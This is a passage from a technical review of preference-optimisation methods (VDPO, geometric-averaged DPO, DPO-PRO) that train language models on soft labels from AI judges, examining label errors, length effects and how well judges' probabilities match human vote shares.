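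But DPO's answers were also 2.7 times as long as the average winner in the longer group. A model imitating winners that average 776 and 1,350 would not write answers of 3,641, however the two groups were weighted, so DPO had gone well beyond the data. VDPO's limit on the margin would shorten such answers even if every pair had the same target. The training settings may also have hurt DPO. The learning rate was three times the rate used for Pythia on Reddit, and hard labels keep increasing the margin for as long as training lasts. A lower rate or an earlier stop might have prevented some of the rambling.

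The published samples show the kinds of differences that the win rates measure. When asked for the legal term for a bank's use of consumer reports to make unsolicited credit offers, the DPO model chose "Approving" and wrote several hundred words about loans and insurance, while the VDPO model correctly answered "Prescreening" in a single line. Given an error-filled message about a credit card to correct, the DPO model added a long note about the limitations of AI assistants. The VDPO model returned a corrected message, although it too changed some of the meaning.

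Correcting for length usually lowers a wordy model's win rate, because judges tend to prefer long answers. But it raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaFarm from 53.9% to 58.1%, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo was scoring these answers lower because they were long. So on new prompts, VDPO's advantage over DPO seems to come entirely from writing less. Users would welcome shorter answers, but a developer could get them without any scores. On UltraFeedback prompts, VDPO still leads by 4.7 points after the correction, down from 7.3, so something besides length may have improved there.

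### Does VPO work without votes?

Cho and colleagues conclude that their framework is effective even without voting information, because developers can generate the scores themselves. This is right in the sense that the formula accepts any positive numbers, and training on the pseudo-votes produced a model that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the SFT model about 57% of the time.

The experiments do not directly test whether GPT-4 scores can replace votes, because those with votes and those with scores used different prompts, responses and SFT models. The most direct test would be to have GPT-4 score the Reddit comments, train one model on those scores and another on the real votes, and compare the two. VDPO's win rate on AlpacaFarm was nearly the same with votes (57.1%) and with scores (56.9%), but each figure is relative to a different SFT model, so the similarity is little evidence that scores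 work as well as votes.

The result also comes from a single small model. In the Reddit experiments, a tiny change to c changed the same model's win rate by 8 points, so a 7.3-point lead from one run could be partly luck. Cho and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on LLaMA, where VDPO had made by far the largest difference.

The 500 UltraFeedback prompts came from the training set, so the "in-domain" columns measure how the models behave on prompts they were trained on. This does not obviously favour VDPO, because DPO had trained on the same prompts, but VDPO clearly wins only in those columns. AlpacaFarm is the better guide to new prompts, and there the evidence for VDPO is slight.

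GPT-4 scored the training responses, and GPT-4-Turbo, a closely related model, judged which of the trained models' answers were better. DPO learned only which response GPT-4 had scored higher, whereas VDPO also learned by how much. If GPT-4 has preferences that people do not share, VDPO had more information from which to learn them, and GPT-4-Turbo would probably favour its answers as a result. The experiment suggests that a model can learn from the score gaps, but it included no human judgements, so it cannot show that the gaps track the strength of human preferences.

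### When a 1 becomes a 10

In November 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, sorted UltraFeedback's winning responses by score and found many bad ones at the top. GPT-4's written critiques of these responses were scathing, but their overall scores were 10. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a discussion among Argilla's developers, reported that the cause was a bug. Responses that deserved a score of 1 or less had received 10, or sometimes another high score such as 8 or 7.5.

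The developers ran a sentiment classifier on the critiques and found about 1,800 scores of 10 paired with a clearly negative critique, or about 3% of all prompts. The count is rough, since the classifier rated at least one harshly negative critique as 99% positive. The errors were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale. Among the roughly 10,000 prompts whose best response had scored 9 or more, higher scores went with more negative critiques (correlation −0.60).

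The way developers build the binarized pairs makes the problem worse, because they choose the response with the highest score as the winner. Since 10 is the maximum score, nearly every false 10 becomes a winner, and the model learns to imitate responses that GPT-4 judged useless.

Suppose a useless response deserves a 1, but the bug gives it a 10, and it is paired with a decent response that scored 7. The table shows the target probability that the useless response is better, using the correct score and the false one.

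| Label | Target with the correct score of 1 | Target with the false score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 | 1 |
| VPO with raw scores as votes | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| VPO with 2^score | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The incorrect score of 10 raises the number of pseudo-votes from 2 to 1,024, which moves VDPO's stopping point for the pair from −3.76 to +2.07. This is still better than a hard label, but exponentiating the scores removes most of the protection that raw scores would have given.

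False tens can also take up a larger share of the training under VDPO than under DPO, because VDPO gives more weight to pairs with larger score gaps. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight of 0.5, so 1,800 bad pairs out of 63,967 account for about 3% of the total weight. VDPO gives a correct pair with scores of 8 and 7 a weight of 0.17, but gives a pair with a false 10 and a 7 a weight of 0.39. If all the correct pairs had a one-point gap, the bad ones would account for about 6% of the total. With two-point gaps, they would account for just under 4%.

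It is unclear whether this affected the VPO results. Cho and colleagues published them in 2024, well after Argilla's report, but do not specify which version of the data they used. If the errors remained, they may have contributed to the odd pattern in response length. Some of the false tens went to responses that contained no answer, or only an offer to help with something else, and these would have been short winners with large score gaps. The errors affected only 3% of the pairs, so they probably cannot explain all of the difference between 776 and 1,350. Another possible cause is simple factual questions, where a short correct answer easily beats a wrong one.

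The bug is easy to fix by dividing the suspect scores by 10, as suggested in Argilla's discussion. This would reduce 1,024 pseudo-votes to 2. Ordinary inconsistency in GPT-4's scoring is harder to fix. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that choosing winners by the average of the four aspect ratings, instead of the overall score, changed the winner for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts. The bug accounts for only a small share of these changes. Many of the others probably involved ties or near-ties, where a slight change in GPT-4's standards is enough to reverse the order.

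Argilla used the new winners to train a model called Notus, following the recipe for Zephyr, an open model trained on the overall scores. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark to Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored 7.30 to Zephyr's 7.34 on MT-Bench. Replacing nearly half of the winners made almost no difference to these results, which fits the idea that many of the pairs were close.

Soft targets should be useful on such pairs if the gap between GPT-4's scores is accurate. But if one score is off by one point, a target that should be 0.67 becomes 0.50 or 0.80. VPO's prior was meant to account for this kind of uncertainty in small samples of votes, but it has no effect when each side has hundreds of pseudo-votes.

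## Losses designed for AI-made probabilities: geometric averaging and a robust variant

VPO converts GPT-4's scores into vote counts to fit a formula made for human votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and the University of Tokyo, instead leaves the AI labeller's probability as it is and changes the loss that uses it. With this loss, a model learns quickly from pairs with a clear winner and hardly at all from near-ties.

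### Averaging the two likelihoods

DPO compares the model's probability for the winner with its probability for the loser. Furuta and colleagues replace each of these with a weighted geometric average of both, which is a product of powers whose exponents add up to 1. If the soft target p for the first response is at least one half, the replacements are

winner: π(y₁|x)^p · π(y₂|x)^(1−p)

loser: π(y₁|x)^(1−p) · π(y₂|x)^p

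They do the same for the SFT model. Strictly, each average also needs a normalising constant, but they treat the constants as fixed and leave them out. Dividing the first line by the second subtracts the exponents, and p − (1 − p) is 2p − 1:

winner / loser = [π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)]^(2p−1)

Inside a logarithm, an exponent becomes a factor in front. The margin m in DPO's loss therefore becomes (2p − 1)m:

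L(m) = −log σ((2p − 1)m)

push = (2p − 1) · [1 − σ((2p − 1)m)]

With p = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. With p = 0.55 the factor is 0.1, and with p = 0.5 it is zero, so the pair has no effect on training.

At the start of training, when m is 0, the push is (2p − 1)/2. This equals p − ½, which is also the push from cross-entropy on the same soft target (the general DPO loss). The two losses differ only once the margin has moved. For p = 0.67, the pushes are:

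| Margin m | Hard label | Cross-entropy on soft target | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.31 | +0.07 |

At a margin of 2, the model implies a probability of 0.88. Cross-entropy pushes the margin down because the label is only 0.67, and 0.67 − 0.88 = −0.21. Geometric averaging first shrinks the margin to 0.34 × 2 = 0.68, which gives a probability of σ(0.68) ≈ 0.66. It therefore pushes the margin up, with a force of 0.34 × (1 − 0.66), or about 0.11.

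### Does it limit the margin?

Furuta and colleagues present geometric averaging as a remedy for DPO's tendency to let margins grow without limit, and in their training curves the margin does grow more slowly than under DPO. But for any p above one half, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. At p = 0.67, its gradient starts at a third of DPO's with a hard label, exceeds it beyond a margin of about 2, and is almost four times as large at a margin of 4.

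The general reason, given by He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *SP^2DPO*, is that a weight in front of the loss only scales the push, whereas a factor inside σ also changes when the push fades. A smaller factor makes each push weaker but delays the point at which the pushes fade. Geometric averaging in effect gives each pair its own β by multiplying the shared β by 2p − 1. In the SP^2DPO method, AI judges rate how large and how certain the difference between two responses is, and the ratings set a β between 0.03 and 0.3 for each pair. Compared with a well-tuned single β, this improved the length-controlled win rate for two of four models.

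In a theoretical appendix, Furuta and colleagues assume that the reward gap under geometric averaging is 2p − 1 times the gap under DPO. This holds for the first training step. But if both methods trained until they reached the same loss on a pair, the gap under geometric averaging would be larger than DPO's by a factor of 1/(2p − 1), or about three for p = 0.67. Geometric averaging therefore limits the gap only if training stops early enough. Training did stop early enough in the experiments, because the researchers chose among checkpoints saved before the model's answers began to exceed the length limit.

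They also raised β from 0.1 for DPO to 0.3 for geometric averaging on most datasets, to make up for the weaker pushes. At β = 0.3, a pair with p = 0.67 trains almost as it would in ordinary DPO, since 0.3 × 0.34 is about 0.10. Clearer pairs get a larger effective β, so their pushes fade after a smaller change in the model's odds. This could explain some of the slower growth.

### Labels, datasets and win rates

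As in Lee and colleagues' RLAIF experiments, the researchers used PaLM 2 L as the labeller, read its token probabilities and averaged them over both orders of the responses. They rounded these probabilities to make the hard labels, so every method learned from the same judgements, unlike those in the RLAIF comparison.

On the standard summarisation and helpfulness pairs, most of the labeller's probabilities for the winner fell either between 0.50 and 0.55 or above 0.95. A labeller that is nearly certain every time but has some position bias would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, geometric averaging mostly filters out position bias on these pairs.

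To get more moderate labels, Furuta and colleagues paired the original winners with new responses from PaLM 2 L. This gave about 93,000 pairs of summaries, 44,000 of helpful dialogue and 42,000 of harmless dialogue. They also built about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday goals, such as seeing a movie, each with one plan written by a person and one by PaLM 2 L. A "skewed" version of this set leaves out every pair with a probability of 0.8 or more.

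They trained PaLM 2 XS on these pairs and used PaLM 2 L as the judge. The baselines included DPO, IPO and soft-target versions of both. They call the soft-target version of DPO conservative DPO. It uses each pair's own p, so it is the same loss as VDPO. The table shows the percentage of times the judge preferred each model's response to one from PaLM 2 L.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless | Plans | Plans, skewed |
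|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO, hard labels | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| DPO, cross-entropy on soft targets | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| DPO, geometric averaging | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| IPO, hard labels | 20.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 |
| IPO, soft targets | 19.7 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| IPO, geometric averaging | 21.9 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58.7 | 54.1 |

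Geometric averaging beat hard-label DPO by 2 to 3 points on every dataset, and the judge preferred it in about 70% of direct comparisons with the baselines. The pattern was similar with the open models Gemma 2B and 7B. The researchers report statistically significant gains, but they ran each setting once, so the test does not account for chance variation between training runs.

The geometric version of IPO did best on summaries and dialogue. It keeps IPO's target margin of ½ for every pair and multiplies the loss by (2p − 1)², so the probability affects only each pair's weight.

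A bigger concern is that the plans differ in length. For the goal "grab other dirty laundry", the published sample plans have three steps with cross-entropy, six with DPO and seven with geometric averaging, which adds checking the pockets and securing the lid of the basket. For accepting a survey task, the plans have six, eight and eleven steps respectively. The judge's instructions call for complete and informative plans, and Furuta and colleagues report no correction for length. The judge was also the labeller, although it agreed with people on 81.3% of 861 pairs of plans.

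Whether to ignore near-ties is unsettled. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which gives more weight to pairs with a small margin because they are informative. It also beat its baselines on summarisation.

### Objective mismatch

Cross-entropy did surprisingly badly on the plans, winning only 36% of comparisons against responses from GPT-4, while DPO won 66% and geometric averaging 72%. Yet cross-entropy was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the labeller would prefer. Furuta and colleagues call this "objective mismatch", meaning that a loss can fit the preference probabilities better and still produce worse text. DPO predicted 94% of the labeller's choices correctly on pairs like those in training, but only 62% when one plan came from GPT-4 and 66% when one came from GPT-3.5.

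A toy problem with 100 possible responses illustrates the idea. The reward rises steadily from the first response to the last, and the training data cluster around the 20th and the 70th. Cross-entropy recovered the preferences accurately, but the resulting model's most probable response was still in the low-reward cluster. DPO and geometric averaging, which exaggerate the rewards, moved probability to better responses.

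For example, suppose the SFT model gives a mediocre answer 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and 70% of people prefer the better one. With β = 1, an accurate fit multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7/3, which raises its probability to 37%. A model that always gives its most probable answer will still give the mediocre one. If training exaggerates the reward gap from 0.85 to 2, the better answer's probability rises to 65%, and the model gives that answer instead.

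But lowering β, which weakens the penalty for leaving the SFT model, can give the same result with accurate preferences. At β = 0.4 the better answer reaches 68%. Furuta and colleagues compared values of β for DPO and for geometric averaging but report no such comparison for cross-entropy, so I would be cautious about blaming the loss itself, though the toy problem may also exaggerate the effect. At the β of 0.1 used for the plans, a target of 0.7 already multiplies the odds by about 4,800.

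Other results are mixed. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF*, the variant that became better at classifying preferences also wrote worse responses, which fits the idea of a mismatch.

 

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* also reports a variant that samples comparisons differently. This variant produced better responses than the DPO baselines and still classified preferences well. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* uses plain cross-entropy on soft targets and beat its baselines at writing answers (MT-Bench) and classifying preferences (RewardBench). Even in Furuta and colleagues' own work, cross-entropy did slightly better than DPO when they trained one model on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together.

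### DPO-PRO: allowing for error in the score

Geometric averaging treats the labeller's probability as correct. When Furuta and colleagues corrupted the labels for the plans at a rate of 30%, geometric averaging's win rate fell from 85.5% to 81.1%, while DPO's fell from 83.2% to 79.6%. Geometric averaging still had the higher win rate, though its drop was slightly larger.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) assume in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* that the score may be wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a score q between 0 and 1 for each pair, and they list three ways to get one from an AI labeller. A developer can ask the labeller several times which response is better and average the answers, ask it to state a number, or read the probabilities of its answer tokens. Stated numbers need particular care because language models' stated confidence is often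 miscalibrated and changes with the prompt, according to *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026).

DPO-PRO then allows the true probability p to lie anywhere within a band around q:

|p − q| ≤ √(ρ · q(1 − q))

The developer chooses ρ. The right-hand side has the same form as the typical error of a vote share from n votes, √(p(1 − p)/n), with ρ in place of 1/n. Setting ρ to 0.1 therefore allows for about as much error as in a sample of ten votes.

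Training uses whichever value of p within the band makes the current model's loss largest. This is the lower end if the model favours the first response and the upper end if it favours the second. The push is this worst-case p minus σ(m). For q = 0.67 and ρ = 0.1, the band runs from 0.52 to 0.82. At a margin of 2, the push is 0.52 − 0.88 = −0.36. The margin stops at 0.09, compared with 0.71 under cross-entropy.

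Kim and colleagues show that the DPO-PRO loss equals the ordinary soft-target loss plus a penalty. When the score q is not close to 0 or 1, the penalty is √(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |m|, where the square root is the most q is allowed to shift and |m| is the size of the margin. If that shift could bring q to one half, the penalty outweighs the preference and holds the margin at zero. With ρ = 0.1, this happens for every score between 0.35 and 0.65. Geometric averaging also learns little from such pairs, but it leaves their margins wherever training on other pairs has moved them, while DPO-PRO pulls them back toward zero.

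The allowance disappears when q is exactly 0 or 1, because q(1 − q) is then zero. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the work, notes that the loss becomes ordinary DPO in that case. A labeller that gives the same answer ten times out of ten therefore gets no allowance for error, even if it is consistently wrong. The paper suggests replacing a q of 1 with 1 − ε where a developer wants more caution.

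### Tests on UltraFeedback and maternal health

In the first test, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback. They took the "true" probabilities from a reward model and mixed in a fraction α of the opposite preference. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives the win rates in per cent. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust method that allows for error in the whole dataset, including the prompts and responses.

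| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO leads only at α = 0.6, which is an unusual setting. The scores contain no information at α = 0.5, and above that they favour the wrong response. At α = 0.6, for example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42. A method that learns less from its labels will do better when most of them are reversed, so a lead of one or two points there is weak evidence of how well DPO-PRO handles ordinary noise. By the reward model's own scores, DPO-PRO with a small ρ also led without noise, but not at α = 0.3.

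The second test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. In the simulation, health workers can call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A user writes a priority, such as focusing on young mothers with low incomes, and the language model turns it into a line of code that scores mothers to decide who should get a call. The code is hard to judge because its quality depends on which mothers end up getting calls. GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated outcomes for 9,500 pairs of scoring functions, ten times each, and q was the average of its answers for each pair.

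DPO-PRO scored higher than DPO at every setting when outcomes were judged by human-designed reward functions. Without added noise, DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797, while DPO scored 5,465. Surprisingly, adding noise at α = 0.3 improved every method and raised DPO to 5,707. This increase was about 70% of the gain that the best version of DPO-PRO achieved over DPO without added noise. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already poor and that the extra noise kept the models from overfitting to them.

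The results were less favourable to DPO-PRO when GPT-4o-mini judged the outcomes, with DPO-PRO ahead at some values of ρ and behind at others. In the workshop version, which used the larger Llama 3 8B, DPO won 55% of comparisons without noise and DPO-PRO won 35%. With noise, DPO won 45% and DPO-PRO won 64%. Results this variable make it hard to attribute any single one to the loss.

A Gemini 2.0 system that revises its code after each simulation earned a reward of 6,073, more than any of the trained models. However, it takes longer as the number of mothers grows, and it requires access to an outside company's model, which can be a problem with private health data.

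### What each loss assumes about the probability

Cross-entropy is the right loss if the AI's probability equals the share of people who prefer the response. Geometric averaging only needs the probability to be on the correct side of one half, and further from one half for pairs that deserve more weight. The overall scale of 2p − 1 matters little, because halving it for every pair and doubling β leaves the loss unchanged. DPO-PRO suits a probability that approximates the vote share with about as much error as a small sample of votes would have.

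Suppose 60% of people prefer a response but the labeller reports 0.90. Cross-entropy moves the margin towards 2.20, but the correct value is 0.41. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 stops at 1.42, which is better but still far too high. Geometric averaging gives the pair a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.2 and sets no limit on the margin. If the labeller picks the wrong winner, all three train the model in the wrong direction.

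Random label noise is also easier to withstand than a shared bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports how accurately models trained on corrupted labels predicted preferences. With 40% of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66% to 59%. When the flips depended on response length, it fell to 45%, below both chance and plain DPO's 52%. Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO only with noise that did not depend on the responses' content.

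A newer method looks for labels that the model in training contradicts, without using the AI's probability. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every label a weight of 1 at first, lower it if the model strongly disagrees, and can reverse the label. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the resulting models beat one trained with DPO on clean labels. Luo et al. also prove a limit on what a single label can reveal. If people split 67 to 33 on a pair and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even the best possible test will be wrong about whether it was flipped a third of the time. The method also depends on most labels being right. A model that has picked up a labeller's bias towards long answers will agree with the biased labels, so their weights stay at 1.

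## Whether an AI's probability matches the human vote share

VDPO and other methods that use cross-entropy on soft targets give the correct margin only if the AI labeller's probability equals the vote share. But a probability of 0.9 for the first response could mean either that 90% of people would prefer it or that the labeller is 90% sure most people would. A developer can't tell which from the number alone.

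### Confidence and vote share

A response's estimated vote share can differ greatly from the probability that most potential voters prefer it. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer the first of two responses. With VPO's prior and c = 1, its estimated vote share is 0.55, and the probability that most potential voters prefer it is about 0.84. If 550 of 1,000 voters prefer it, the estimated share is still 0.55, but that probability rises above 0.999.

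A perfect predictor of the majority therefore outputs 1.0 on this pair. The correct VDPO margin is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a target of 1.0, VDPO becomes ordinary DPO, which sets no limit on the margin. Converting the 1.0 into 100 pseudo-votes for the first response and none for the second, with c = 1, would limit the margin to log 101, or 4.62, which is 23 times too large. With β at 0.1, the correct margin multiplies the model's odds in favour of the first response by about 7, while a margin of 4.62 multiplies them by about 10²⁰, which would all but eliminate a response that 45% of people prefer.

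The opposite mistake, estimating an even split when most people agree, is milder. A labeller that cannot follow a technical answer may assign equal probability to 90% and 10% of people preferring it, which makes its best estimate of the share 0.5. VDPO then holds the margin at 0 when it should be 2.20 or −2.20, so the model learns nothing from a pair with a clear winner.

Ordinary calibration tests do not show whether an AI labeller's probability matches the human vote share, because they compare that probability with how often the labeller's answer matches the majority's. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong test for tasks on which people inherently disagree, and proposes comparing the probabilities with the human votes on each item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*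 (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of people choose one label and a model predicts that label with 100% confidence. The model's calibration error is zero, even though 40% of people disagree with its answer.

### ChaosNLI: 100 people per item

Testing properly whether an AI's probability matches the human vote share requires many human labels on the same item. ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset from 2020, has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 items. In two of its three parts, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, which is more like judging a preference pair. The majority of the 100 annotators disagreed with the original dataset's label on 22% of items.

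In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) compared these votes with the answers of several language models. They estimated each model's distribution either from the log-probabilities of its answer tokens or by sampling many answers and counting them. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. With two options, this is the gap between the model's probability and the vote share. The table shows results for AlphaNLI and for the 100 items in ChaosNLI with the most disagreement.

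| Model | AlphaNLI, accuracy | AlphaNLI, distance from votes | Most contested, accuracy | Most contested, distance from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 84.9% | 0.154 | 52.0% | 0.362 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 76.5% | 0.249 | 50.0% | 0.494 |
| Stable Vicuna | 55.6% | 0.368 | 42.7% | 0.240 |

GPT-3 was nearly certain of its answer on most items, including many that divided people. Stable Vicuna was unsure about almost everything, so its probabilities were closer to the human vote shares on the contested items than any other model's. Lee, An and Thorne attribute this to coincidence, since Stable Vicuna was the least accurate model overall. A labeller that always reports 0.5 would score very well on a test containing only divided items, so a useful test must also include items on which people mostly agree.

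Newer models also do worse where people disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for one verdict each on 1,000 ChaosNLI items and compared their votes on each item with the 100 human votes. By the same measure, the distance was 0.192 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.345 on the third where they agreed least. Nine people drawn at random would also differ from the true shares, but only by about 0.18 on a question that splits people evenly three ways. The remaining gap arises partly because the models tend to make the same errors.

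ChaosNLI is still an indirect test of preference labels. People disagree about inference mostly because a sentence is ambiguous, whereas they may disagree about two chatbot answers because they want different things.

### Preference pairs with several votes

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more votes per pair. They took 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto, made ten pairs of responses for each, and had 25 people compare every pair, for 12,500 labels in total. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. The researchers then checked how well the score gaps from reward models and four AI judges, including GPT-4o and versions of Prometheus, matched the human score gaps. The correlation dropped substantially on the pairs where annotators disagreed most, and on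 those where many annotators thought the two responses were about equally good.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's better-known claims about how similar different models' answers are, but this result is not among the three they examine. However, the correlation would fall on near-tied pairs even if judges' errors were no larger, because the human scores vary less there. Suppose a judge's gap equals the human gap plus random error, and the correlation over all pairs is 0.60. On a subset where the human gaps vary half as much, the same error gives a correlation of 0.35. The drop therefore does not prove that judges make larger errors on contested pairs, but it does mean that a judge's score gap on near-ties is mostly error, which a formula like 2^score would turn into a preference.

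Smaller studies from 2026 had similar results. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an AI judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, and two people agreed 56% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. If every pair of arguments split people in the same proportions, 56% agreement between individuals would imply a split of about 67 to 33, so a random person would side with the majority 67% of the time, compared with the judge's 72%. The correlation between the judge's choices and the share of people preferring an argument was 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that share.

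In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response in a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A judge giving binary verdicts scored 0.93 on those items but 0.755 on items where no label had a majority.

Some apparent disagreement is about whether to call a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five annotators compare 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed. A developer has to decide how to count ties. If three people prefer the first response and two call a tie, the vote share is 0.8 when each tie counts as half a vote and 1.0 when ties are left out. The VDPO margin stops growing at 1.39 in the first case and grows without limit in the second. A labeller that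 can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that many people see no difference.

### The mean of a judge's distribution

Developers can get closer to the vote share by using the mean of a judge's probability distribution over verdicts or scores. The usual method uses only the mode, which is the most likely verdict or score. Suppose a judge gives one response a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another 7 with probability 0.55 and 6 with probability 0.45. Both modes are 7, so the usual method produces a tie. The means are 7.4 and 6.55, which show a preference for the first response.

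Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode across four judges, several prompt formats and two benchmarks, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain most of the difference. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without giving an explanation, the mode produced ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. When the judge only chooses between two responses, the mean is the soft target that Bai and colleagues used, and the mode is the hard label.

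Accuracy only measures whether the AI picks the winner, so Wang and colleagues also measured its squared error against the average human judgement on MT-Bench. This error is lowest when the prediction equals the vote share. Using the mean reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.145 to 0.097 when it scored responses separately. Written reasoning removed much of the benefit because it concentrates the probability on one verdict. When GPT-4o compared two responses directly and could call a tie, the error of the mean was 0.132 with an explanation and 0.097 without one.

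The spread of a judge's distribution is a much poorer guide to which pairs people disagree on. On the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human judgement, the rank correlation between the judge's spread and the human spread was only 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o and about zero to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons have about 2.6 human judgements each, which is too few to measure disagreement well, so the true relationship may be stronger. But the researchers found no correlation on the preference pairs of HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset, where both judges had severe position bias.

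### Asking for the proportion

A developer can ask the AI labeller to estimate the vote share directly instead of inferring it from a verdict. Ni and colleagues gave models the annotators' guidelines, told them to consider why people might disagree, and asked what proportion of annotators would choose a given label. Their other method was to ask for the most likely human label ten times and count the answers. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2's preference pairs.

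Stated proportions matched the human shares better than counts of repeated answers did in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items and 98.3% on contested ones. Counting was usually better at finding the majority label. Averaging repeated verdicts, one of the three ways to get a soft score that Kim and colleagues list, therefore seems well suited to picking a winner but poorly suited to estimating a vote share.

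The effect of reasoning depended on the model's training. The table shows the results on HelpSteer2 for stated proportions, averaged over the five model sizes. The spread correlation measures whether a model predicts more disagreement where people disagree more. The error is the average gap between the stated and actual shares. "Reasoning models" are from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

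| Method | Spread correlation, random pairs | Error, random pairs | Error, contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no reasoning | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Ordinary model, written reasoning | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Reasoning model | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |

Across all five datasets, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on contested items, and lengthening their reasoning rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's prediction was based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while V3's took people's different backgrounds into account.

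Written reasoning helps ordinary models here but had the opposite effect for Wang and colleagues, probably because the models were answering different questions. When a judge has to name a winner, its reasoning settles on one side and its probabilities shift towards that side. A model that has to estimate a proportion can use its reasoning to list each side's arguments and still answer 60%.

Even the best of these estimates are less accurate than always answering 0.5. In every contested pair, between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so a constant answer of 0.5 would be wrong by at most 0.17. The lowest error for any model size and prompt in this comparison was 0.18. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the results on HelpSteer2 worse in most settings.

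### Recalibrating against human votes

If a labeller's probabilities are too extreme on average, a sample of human votes can correct them. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the labeller's log-odds by a constant T:

corrected p = σ(log[p/(1 − p)] / T)

Suppose a developer collects five votes on each of 200 pairs. For half the pairs, the AI labeller gave a probability of 0.95, and 70% of the votes went to the response it favoured. For the other half, it gave 0.80, and 60% of the votes went to that response. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.70 are 0.85, so T should be 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5. The second group gives 1.39/0.41, or about 3.4, so one value of T fits both groups. If the groups gave clearly different values, the developer would choose the T that minimises cross-entropy loss on the votes.

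| Labeller's probability | Corrected with T = 3.5 | VDPO margin before | VDPO margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.31 |

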